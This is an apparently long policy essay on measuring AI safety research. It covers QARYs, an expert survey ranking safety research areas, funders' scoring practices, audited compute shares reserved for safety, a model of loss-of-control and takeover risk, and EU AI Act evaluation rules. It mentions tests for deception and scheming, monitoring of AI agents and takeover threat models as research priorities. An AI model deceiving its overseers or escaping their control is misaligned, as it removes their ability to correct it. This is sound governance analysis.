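QARYs are easier to estimate than microdooms. An organiser knows what a workshop cost and how many people came, and five years later can look up what they have published. The modellers recommend doing this in future assessments and comparing participants with similar researchers who didn't take part. This feedback could correct the worst inputs within a few years. Microdoom estimates can never be checked in a comparable way, because the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about one project's contribution, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late.

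QARYs are a narrow measure. They exclude work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders, however much it reduces the risk, and they don't reflect the results of research. A team that spends a year testing models and finds nothing earns as many QARYs as an equally able team whose discovery stops a dangerous release. A funder who wants to compare research laboratories would therefore need a different measure, and the modellers suggest influential citations.

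They also suggest a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goals. Suppose an advocacy group would avert 50 microdooms per $1 million. If each QARY averts 0.01 microdooms, the NeurIPS workshop averts 33 per $1 million, and the advocacy group is better. If each QARY averts 0.1, the workshop averts about 330 and is much better. A funder choosing between two workshops doesn't need to know this rate, which is a good reason to use QARYs there. But the choice between a workshop and a lobbying campaign depends on the rate, and no one has a good way to measure it.

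### Ratings from 53 experts

A funder could avoid both units by asking experts which research looks promising. Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research. About one in ten took part. These 53 people rated only areas in which they had expertise, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for two statements:

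- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million in additional investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The product of the two averages is the area's "promise", with a maximum of 25. The table gives the number of raters in brackets.

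| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
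| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 76 | Theory of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Six of the top ten areas are about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but the ranking isn't firm because each area had only three or four raters. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top area had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. The abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, also called *Expert Survey*, makes the stronger claim that the rankings may support decisions about where to put resources.

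Another 29 areas got no rank, because fewer than three people rated their importance or tractability. They include every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and tests of whether AI can automate AI research. A funder who reads the ranking as a complete list would give these areas nothing, although the survey contains almost no evidence about them.

Averages also hide how much the experts disagree. On the tractability of finding hidden capabilities in models, 16 raters averaged 4.25 with a variance of only 0.20. On the tractability of building verifiable and robust AI architectures, 12 raters averaged 3.33 with a variance of 2.97. That average looks like mild approval, but evidently some raters thought $10 million would achieve a lot and others thought it would achieve next to nothing. The survey's biggest disagreements tend to be about building safety mechanisms,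 and its strongest agreement is about evaluation and monitoring. Ranking by averages places a contested project in the middle, although the disagreement can be a reason to fund a small pilot, because its result could change a large decision.

### Whether the ratings measure marginal value

The tractability question comes closer to measuring marginal value than most of the scores in earlier sections, because it is about additional money. The amount is $10 million for every area, so no area ranks higher just because a respondent imagined a larger grant.

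The importance question partly undoes this because it asks about solving the whole area. Suppose $10 million would solve half of the problem in one area and a hundredth of it in another. Experts could strongly agree in both cases that the progress would be significant and measurable. If solving either area completely would do the same good, both areas get the same promise score, even though the money does 50 times as much good in the first.

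Like the airline impact numbers, the ratings are only ranks. They measure how strongly people agree, not how much harm they expect the research to prevent. Someone who is sure that one area would prevent a disaster with 200 deaths and that another would prevent one with 200 million can answer 5 for both.

A larger budget could change the order, too. Access control ranks 44th because experts doubted that $10 million would achieve much, though they considered it more important than tests of hacking ability. O'Brien and colleagues think areas like this need larger programmes over several years. As with the long hacking task in the first section, most of the benefit may come only after a lot of spending, and a survey about the first $10 million will not measure that benefit.

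Different people rated different areas, and many of them presumably work in the areas they rated. Since the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether they favoured their own field. Of the 53, 52 found at least one area that deserved a 4 or more on both questions. Giving one area a 5 took nothing away from any other. A future survey could give each expert an imaginary $100 million to divide among areas, and then ask how the split would change with twice as much. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be opinions about the next dollar. (One respondent raised a different worry about the top area, that forecasting capabilities could also help developers to advance them.)

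### How funders choose

Trazzi (September 2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities. Researchers and grantmakers replied that there were a few rough ones, including a set from 2021, but nothing like GiveWell's regular comparisons.

Funders use such estimates privately. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said the organization uses them to look for the best opportunities for the next donation. Open Philanthropy lists cost-effectiveness among the criteria for its AI governance grants, along with the applicant's track record and judgement, but weighs these criteria together without a formula.

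The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to a single score. One of its managers investigated each application and rated it from −5 to +5 after considering benefits, drawbacks and cost. Others could add ratings, and the fund paid for the project if the average exceeded a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. The threshold acts like the common level of marginal value in the first section, below which a project gets nothing. But the fund had no shared rules for turning an application into a number, and it deliberately employed managers with different principles, so a 3 from one manager might not have meant the same as a 3 from another. The fund has since announced that it is closing.

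In 2025 the head of an advocacy group criticised these funders for having no written scoring rules. Several of them had turned his group down, so he had an interest in the matter, but the rejection letters he published do lack scores and benchmarks. He had previously worked on grants for homelessness services in the US, where federal law required a scoring table. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the number of apartments it had promised, and up to three for getting clients health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to score applications in a similar way, but to be free to overrule the points if they did so in writing.

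One grantmaker answered that applicants would chase the points. An advocacy group that earned points for meetings with Congress could arrange hundreds of useless ones. That seems fixable, for instance by scoring the quality of the meetings separately. A bigger problem is that AI governance grants give funders very little feedback on what works, as the critic himself accepts, whereas an inspector can count apartments. A table for such grants would make decisions more consistent and easier to dispute, but for a long time nobody would know whether its points went to the right projects.

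In the discussion that Trazzi started, Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for herself, said that estimates may not be worth publishing because AI changes so fast that they soon go out of date, and because few small donors would use them. A staff member of the funding platform Manifund added that large funders get their money anyway and take a risk when they criticise people in such a small field. These are reasons not to publish scores, which could still be useful inside an organisation. Manifund hoped to publish some rough results itself. By April 2026 it had produced one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and had no others in preparation.

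Neel Nanda, another participant, thought a general ranking was hopeless because people disagree about too many fundamentals, but he saw some promise in estimates for one worldview at a time. The CAIS models would be easy to publish in that form. One column could show estimates for the student group and the undergraduate stipends at a high discount rate, and another could show them at a low one. Donors could use the column that matches their beliefs.

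## Reserving a share of compute for safety

A funder who can't rank research projects can still decide how much compute safety work gets in total. The simplest score for this is the percentage of a company's GPU-hours that it uses for safety. A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. A company that runs 100,000 chips around the clock uses 16.8 million GPU-hours a week, and if its safety teams use one million of them, the score is about 6%. In this section, a project is one broad use of a company's compute, such as safety research, capability research (work that makes models stronger) or serving customers.

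The score, the percentage of compute reserved for safety, can be calculated without estimating harm or research quality, and a company or government can use it as a target. But the percentage means little until someone defines the total compute it is based on.

### Pledges and their denominators

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to four years of research on controlling AI much smarter than people. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites both as forerunners of current proposals to slow AI development.

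OpenAI does not seem to have kept its pledge. In May 2024 it disbanded the team that was meant to get the compute, after both its leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled for compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI had published no accounts that outsiders could use to check this.

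The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it was a fifth of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose this compute was a fleet of chips that would run for all four years, while the company's total compute doubled every year. A fifth of the fleet would then be 3.7% of all the compute the company used over the four years, and 1.7% of what it used in the last year.

Newer figures are shares of different totals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that companies reserve at least 25% of their total compute for safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they allocate compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research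 and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety. That figure leaves out the compute that serves customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total is lower. Gan points out that the figure also relies on best-effort labels for a single week.

### How a verified disclosure would work

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that independent auditors verify the reports. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a procedure.

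First, the company logs every workload. The log records who ran the job, when, on what type of chip, and for how many GPU-hours. For research jobs, it also includes the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For work done by a finished model, it records which model ran, how many tokens it processed, and whether the results later feed into training.

Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion can change the score a lot. Suppose safety researchers use 1 million hours on H100s while capability researchers use 1 million hours on a newer chip. Without conversion, safety's share of the compute is half. With conversion, it is 20% if one hour on the newer chip equals four H100 hours, and 29% if it equals 2.5. A chip's advantage can differ from task to task, so an auditor may find several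 defensible ratios. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They admit that capability work is hard to define precisely. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle, for example in spare chips or racks not yet switched on.

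The table shows the company they use as an illustration, before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

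Even with these figures in hand, the company could report several different safety shares.

| Definition of the safety share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other research, as a share of all compute | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, as a share of research compute | 6% | 37% |
| Other research and misuse classifiers, as a share of all compute | 8% | 22% |

After the change, the company would meet a one-third target under the second definition but fall far short under the first. None of the definitions quite measures safety research, because "other research" includes any research that isn't on capabilities, whether or not it makes a model safer.

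The disclosure suits a limit on capability research better than a minimum for safety. In the example, capability research's share of compute falls by 45 points, of which 31 go to customers and only seven to other research. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year. They think a year most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable.

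### Auditing a company that wants to cheat

In Lifland's account, an auditor must check that the compute they can see does what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute out of sight. A company can mislead the auditor on either point.

Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies have more incentive to misreport their compute shares under a binding limit than when they publish them only for information. Under a limit, any capability research a company passes off as something else gives it an advantage over competitors. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

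Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might be using 21%. That would weaken the cap but still leave the company far below the 66% in the example. The same error would make a small minimum for safety useless, because a company that reports a 4% safety share might be doing no safety research. If the 6% is relative to each reported figure, 15% could mean 15.9%, and both rules would work.

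Under the plan, the public could do some of the checking alongside auditors. Every two weeks or so, companies would publish a disclosure with an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research. The projects would be drawn at random, with a higher chance for those that use more compute. If mislabelled capability projects used a tenth of the compute reported as outside capability research, a draw of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they used 1%, the chance would be only 26%. A reader would also have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's own description.

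Work can be mislabeled without a conspiracy, because when a limit constrains researchers, they have a reason to describe borderline work in the convenient way, and managers have a reason not to ask. Dean and Larsen expect this kind of drift and want companies to make explicit statements about the weak points. They also want the disclosures to appear in documents where a false statement has consequences, at first the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires and later financial filings. They hope that executives who are liable for a number will have it checked thoroughly inside the company.

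Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail. Logging alone would be a change for some companies. According to Gan, for example, Anthropic told US securities regulators in October 2026 that it runs its compute as one pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

### Taking the compute from customers or from research

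Setting a minimum for safety means taking compute from some other use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single company that divides its growing compute among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts at practically every mental task. The danger during this period is that humans permanently lose control over AI.

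A regulator tries to make this danger as small as possible within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Gan calls the second limit the service budget. He assumes that value grows with the square root of compute, so customers can keep a share i for which

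√(i / 45%) = 1 − 0.115

This leaves customers with 35.2% of the compute. They lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of the value they get from it. Safety research can grow from 5% to 14.8% of the total while capability research stays at half.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). With a share s of the compute, the stock grows at this speed relative to full-speed development:

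½ + ½√(s / 5%)

The first half needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns about safety by studying the models it has already released. The second half has diminishing returns. Raising safety research's share of compute to 14.8% nearly triples it, but knowledge grows only 36% faster.

The results depend on timing as well as on the share:

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
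|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until AI has covered 30% of the range of capability, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, then falling in steps to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same 11.5% under every rule except the first. Using safety compute early works better because early knowledge reduces all later danger, and because customers lose less while models are weak and the company has few chips. Most pledges promise a constant percentage, which achieves about 72% of the reduction in danger from the best of these rules.

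Under all these rules, the extra compute comes from customers. Taking it from capability research instead slows the company down. By Gan's calculation, each percentage point of compute moved from research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Safety knowledge then has more time to build up before each new level of capability, so a unit of compute taken from research removes 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers. But the delay also means that customers wait longer for the research chips, which become available to them once capability research is finished.

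The better source therefore depends on how much compute customers could use after the takeoff period.

| Share customers can use afterwards | Danger removed per unit of lost services, if customers give up compute | The same, if research gives it up | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Either |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Research |

Customers benefit a lot from research finishing early at 95%, because they can take over all the chips it no longer needs. At 45%, those chips would sit idle, so the only thing customers go without while they wait is the better models.

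The 63.5% threshold depends on the inputs. If regulators allow customers to lose more than about 30% of the value, research becomes the better place to take compute from, even in the first row, because customers would have so little compute that each further cut would hurt more. Research is also the better source if it already takes more than 64% of all compute, since losing one percentage point would then slow it only slightly. Anthropic's filing suggests that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that such a company should take compute for extra safety work from research. He acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and other internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

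### Where the 75% comes from

Gan describes the fall from 75% to 51% as part of a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, not as an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which used it as an example of what risk assessors might conclude. In the same example, strict limits on risk might bring the probability down to 40%. Gan interprets the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Because the model assumes this productivity, it can't provide evidence that safety research works. For someone who already believes that the research is this productive, the model shows how to set aside compute for it and when to do it.

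Gan also runs the model with a starting probability of catastrophe of 25%, which the same kind of rule lowers to 14%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period. H falls by about 49% in both cases, although the probability falls by 11 percentage points here instead of 24. Two regulators would still choose the same division of compute however much they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The threshold of 63.5% doesn't change either.

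Other assumptions matter much more. The main scenario assumes that all danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where danger continues afterwards at the level it had reached and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the quota reduces the risk only slightly. The probability of catastrophe is 99.98% at full speed and 99.25% with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

Gan and the AI Futures Project also appear to disagree about timing. In Gan's model, it is best to spend on safety and make most research cuts early. The AI Futures Project considers a delay most valuable late in the takeoff period, when the risk is highest and stronger AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's main scenario leaves out this help by holding the productivity of safety research constant. He calculates that the ratio of safety compute to customer compute could rise over time only if that productivity grew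 more than about threefold during the period. No one knows whether AI will speed up safety research that much, but this question is much narrower than whether early or late spending is better, and companies could start collecting data on it now.

### When safety work makes models stronger

All of this assumes that an auditor can tell safety research from capability research. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that. It combined each language model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, and found that results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A developer could therefore train a larger model, watch its safety results improve, and present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the study calls safetywashing.

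Gains on such benchmarks can still benefit users, because a model that knows more may make fewer false statements. But the company would have made the same progress anyway. If it is allowed to count the training run as safety work because truthfulness went up, it can meet a compute quota without changing anything.

The 2026 proposals assume that the two kinds of work overlap, but they differ in how they handle the overlap. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture and notes that a regulator knows much less about a project than the company does.

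Under Dean and Larsen's rule, mixed work counts as capability work. This prevents a company from labelling capability research as safety research, but it understates the safety share. Suppose a team finds a training method that makes a model both more honest and better at long tasks. The project's GPU-hours count against the company's cap, so the company has a reason to drop it in favour of a pure safety project that is perhaps less useful. A looser rule would overstate the safety share.

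The AI Futures Project's August proposal avoids the classification. Any research could count towards the 25% minimum, provided that the company published the code and the results. A company that tried to improve its models this way would use its own compute and share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published the work. But researchers may avoid testing the company's best models and methods if they would have to reveal them, which would make the safety work less relevant to the systems that matter most. The group therefore allows some exceptions, for example for code that would give away a model's design, and would begin with a minimum of 5%. At that level, little would be lost if companies spent the whole share on capabilities.

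Gan estimates how much risk comes from not knowing whether safety work also advances capability. He considers 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for one constant division of compute that does tolerably well in all of them. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, not knowing which version is true adds at most 0.28 percentage points of risk. In the other three, it adds up to 5.9 points when freed compute can go to customers. The increase is larger because safety work that also speeds up research delays the company less, so customers lose less and a regulator who knew this could have demanded more safety work. In this model, learning whether safety work advances capability is worth more than learning whether safety research is unproductive. The comparison holds only for the 13 versions Gan chose, and he assumes that someone could learn the answer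 for free and without error.

Outsiders have tried to measure the mix without access to compute records. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, collected the titles of companies' publications and used a language model to estimate whether each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Anyone can repeat this, but it is hard to tell from a title what a project involves, and a short note counts as much as a year of work. The counts are also hard to compare across companies, because Google DeepMind's list is an index of papers while the lists for OpenAI and Anthropic come from blog posts on their websites. According to the post, DeepMind's result is closer to the true share of researchers' time.

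### More GPU-hours, same research

If a safety team halves the compute its experiments need but runs no more of them, its share falls from 6% to about 3%, and the score indicates that the company cares half as much about safety. Wasting compute would raise the score. Gan's model has the same gap between spending and results, though it at least makes an assumption about the returns.

Compute is also only one of the things safety research needs. When Anthropic published its 6%, it said that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company could leave half of a large allocation unused because it employs too few people who know what to do with it. Experts reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, for instance, could do excellent work on a small allocation. The research-years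 in the previous section have the opposite weakness, since they count people but not the equipment those people have.

A required percentage may also change which research gets done. If a company has to use 25% of its compute for safety and its researchers have ideas for only 10%, it can most easily use the remaining 15% on work that can absorb any amount of compute, such as running more monitors or repeating large training experiments. Some of that work would be worthwhile, as the AI Futures Project notes that monitoring gets better with more compute. But a quota isn't based on marginal value, either for safety research as a whole or for the projects within it. Somebody still has to choose between a test of hacking skills and a study of deception, using one of the scores in the earlier sections or their own judgement.

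Dean and Larsen list evaluations under the work that models do inside the company, which they divide into capability work and safety work. A test of hacking skill can belong to either, because developers can use it both to detect a danger and to check whether their latest training method succeeded. Two companies could therefore run identical tests and report different shares of compute for safety. To know how much testing a company does, an outside evaluator would need the disclosure to list it separately.

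### Checking a share now or an outcome later

The best defence of reserving a share of compute is that auditors can soon check whether the company is keeping its promise. GPU-hours leave records, whereas an auditor could not test a promise to lower the risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI had published audited figures every two weeks after its 2023 pledge, outsiders would have seen within months, before the company disbanded the safety team, whether the team was getting its compute.

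The AI Futures Project makes a version of this argument, though it would ultimately prefer a limit on risk, as estimated for each company by several independent assessors. Such a limit would reward a company for using a safer but less efficient design, whereas a compute quota would not. But risk assessments are subjective, companies would lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A fixed share applies equally to every company. The group therefore treats compute shares as an earlier, cruder step, and would adjust the required percentages as measurements of AI capability came in.

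This defence works better for the share of compute that serves customers than for the share reserved for safety. An auditor can verify the customer share by establishing that the customers are real and that the results don't flow back into training. To verify the safety share, the auditor also has to judge what each research project is for, which is where the company's information advantage is greatest. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets neither share. It provides for internal controls and independent auditors, but according to Gan it doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research or which other use should give it up.

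## How EU law weighs the value of a test against its burden

EU law requires companies to test their most advanced AI models, but it doesn't reserve a share of compute for safety either. The general legal principle of proportionality limits how much testing a regulator may demand. In this section, a "project" is an evaluation that a regulator could require for one risk of one model.

### One number that triggers the duty to test

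The EU's AI Act uses a single number to pick out the models that need the most scrutiny. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of very large-scale harm. The company then has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks it finds.

A company can estimate this number before training begins. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens would therefore take 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the duties would apply, although users would hardly notice the difference.

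The Act's recitals treat training compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities. This was reasonable because lawmakers had no agreed tests of capability, larger training runs had usually produced stronger models, and compute use leaves records. When the Act passed, only a handful of models were above the Act's compute threshold.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on AI safety assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. But the Act defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated as those models improve.

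The threshold can also miss dangerous models. It counts only training compute, but AISI's hacking tests showed that a finished model can do much more with a larger token budget. Better training methods produce more capability from the same amount of compute. The Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold, but someone must first notice that the model is dangerous, which usually requires a test.

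The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), and Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let companies rebut the presumption. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

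### More testing when the first results call for it

The threshold determines whether a company has to test a model, but not how much. To decide how much, companies can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which helps them demonstrate compliance. The code makes the amount of testing depend on what earlier tests find, and prescribes no number of trials or sum of money.

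During development, the company runs light, often automated evaluations at trigger points set in advance, such as a stage of development or an amount of training compute. If the results are worrying, or if incidents or monitoring after release suggest a problem, it broadens the assessment or begins a full one. Even without such signs, it must do a full assessment before release, covering four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation) and any other systemic risk it identifies.

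The standards for a full assessment address many of the errors that small budgets cause. According to the appendices on the Future of Life Institute's page, evaluators need enough compute for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the results. Evaluators must also draw out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could. The appendices describe 20 business days or more as appropriate for most risks and methods.

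Independent evaluators normally have to test the model too, so the old threshold is also a problem for the testing budget. A team that spends 20 business days on each risk can complete about 12 assessments a year. Testing ten models for four risks each would require three or four such teams, and testing 200 models would require about 65.

The Code reduces this load by exempting models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, and the company must have no other reason to expect greater risk. This avoids duplicate work, but it relies on benchmarks that can tell the two models apart. A test whose tasks are too easy can give both a perfect score, as the quarter-budget test did. A company using such a test could exempt the stronger model because the weaker one had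 been found safe.

Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they report risk. Samwald and colleagues accept a word such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution, so two companies can follow the Code and produce estimates that nobody can compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds this problem in biology, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Companies also decide how much risk is acceptable, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have to set the limit beforehand and can't adjust it when a release is near.

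### Suitable, necessary and balanced

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary", the first two of the three steps in the EU's proportionality test, which every EU measure has to pass. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what all three steps would mean for a regulator who wants to require an evaluation. It appeared in *Science* in February, after workshops convened by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Several of the authors work at the AI Office but state their personal views, and the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) adds that the article doesn't commit the AI Office.

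An evaluation is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues call this its informational value and suggest four criteria. The table's last column uses problems from earlier sections.

| Criterion | What it asks for | How a test can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | The test resembles real conditions, with noisy inputs and incomplete information | It uses single prompts, while real users have long conversations |
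| Sensitive | The test can detect meaningful changes in performance | Every model already scores 95% |
| Specific | The test has a close link to the risk scenario | Cryptography puzzles stand in for ransom negotiations |
| Rigorous | The test follows measurement science and is valid and reliable | Half the tasks contain errors |

Tests can meet each criterion to different degrees, and Mougan and colleagues leave the minimum to be decided case by case, with advice from scientists. Specificity is easy to lose without noticing. Emmerson and colleagues had a person compare a sample of reworded benchmark items with the originals, and 17% no longer tested the same harm.

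An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Burden includes the money, compute, time and staff needed to develop and run the evaluation. It also includes intrusiveness, for example if evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to interrupt its service.

The last step, balancing, is to judge whether the burden clearly outweighs the benefit. A more probable or more severe harm justifies a more burdensome test, as does low confidence in the existing risk estimate. The same test is a bigger burden for a small company. A €100,000 test costs 1% of annual revenue for a company that earns €10 million a year and 0.001% for one that earns €10 billion. Constraints that a company has imposed on itself count for less, so a firm that has fixed an early launch date shouldn't be able to complain that a four-week test is too slow.

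Taking company size into account is the most questionable part of this step, because a small company's model can help someone build a weapon just as well as a large company's. The Code handles this better than a simple discount would, because it lets small companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluations without lowering the standard of their tests.

### When failing a cheap test is good news

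Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap, unintrusive tests and moving to demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or worrying. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous. A screening test costs €5,000 per model, catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. A thorough test costs €100,000 per model and is always correct. Testing all the models thoroughly would cost €10 million. Screening them all first and thoroughly testing only the 36 that are flagged would cost €4.1 million but miss one dangerous model.

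If the screening test caught only 60% of the dangerous models, the total would fall to €3.8 million and the programme would look slightly more efficient, but it would miss four dangerous models instead of one.

How strongly a model's failure on a screening test suggests that it is safe depends on how the test saves money. If the test makes the task easier than in reality, for example by telling the model where to look, a model that still fails probably can't do the real task. But if the test saves money by stopping the model early, the task is harder than in reality, and failure is weak evidence of safety. Mougan and colleagues have easier tasks in mind when they describe failure as informative. The Code's light evaluations could be of either kind, since they don't have to meet the standards for full assessments.

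A full assessment before release should catch what a bad screening test missed, but that is too late if the model has already caused harm inside the company, as in the Hugging Face breach. Mougan and colleagues use another principle of EU law, precaution, to justify testing until evaluators have enough confidence in the risk estimate. How much confidence is enough is a matter of judgement.

### Three benchmarks for one hacking risk

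Mougan and colleagues illustrate the steps with a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it adds | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | A simplified task: the model sees the code segments that contain artificially planted flaws | Low: self-contained, with a simple loop for repeated attempts |
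| BountyBench | Conditions closer to those of human experts, and tasks from several parts of an attack | Higher: several systems to set up, more compute |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws, realistic work from discovery to exploitation, and stronger statistics | Apparently the highest |

All three pass the suitability step. None covers every kind of cyberattack, but Mougan and colleagues consider it arguably enough that each is specific and realistic for this scenario and that no early evidence suggests it lacks sensitivity or rigour. That is a lenient standard for rigour, because an unaudited benchmark will pass it, as the airline benchmark would have before its errors were found.

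Each benchmark can be run in many ways, with more or fewer tasks or with better tools for the model, so the necessity step compares these variants rather than whole benchmarks. Mougan and colleagues plot each benchmark as a curve of effectiveness against burden and treat every point on the curve as a separate evaluation. An evaluation is necessary if it lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other evaluation is at least as effective at a lower burden.

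They give no figures for effectiveness or cost, so the numbers in this example are invented:

| Evaluation | Effectiveness | Burden | Cheaper evaluation that is at least as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval, short | 20 | €5,000 | None |
| HonestCyberEval, long | 30 | €40,000 | BountyBench, short |
| BountyBench, short | 45 | €30,000 | None |
| BountyBench, long | 60 | €120,000 | CyberGym, short |
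| CyberGym, short | 70 | €100,000 | None |
| CyberGym, long | 80 | €300,000 | None |

Each benchmark has at least one version on the frontier, as Mougan and colleagues conclude about the real benchmarks. The regulator doesn't need all three, but each is "necessary" in the sense that it offers the least burdensome way to reach some level of effectiveness.

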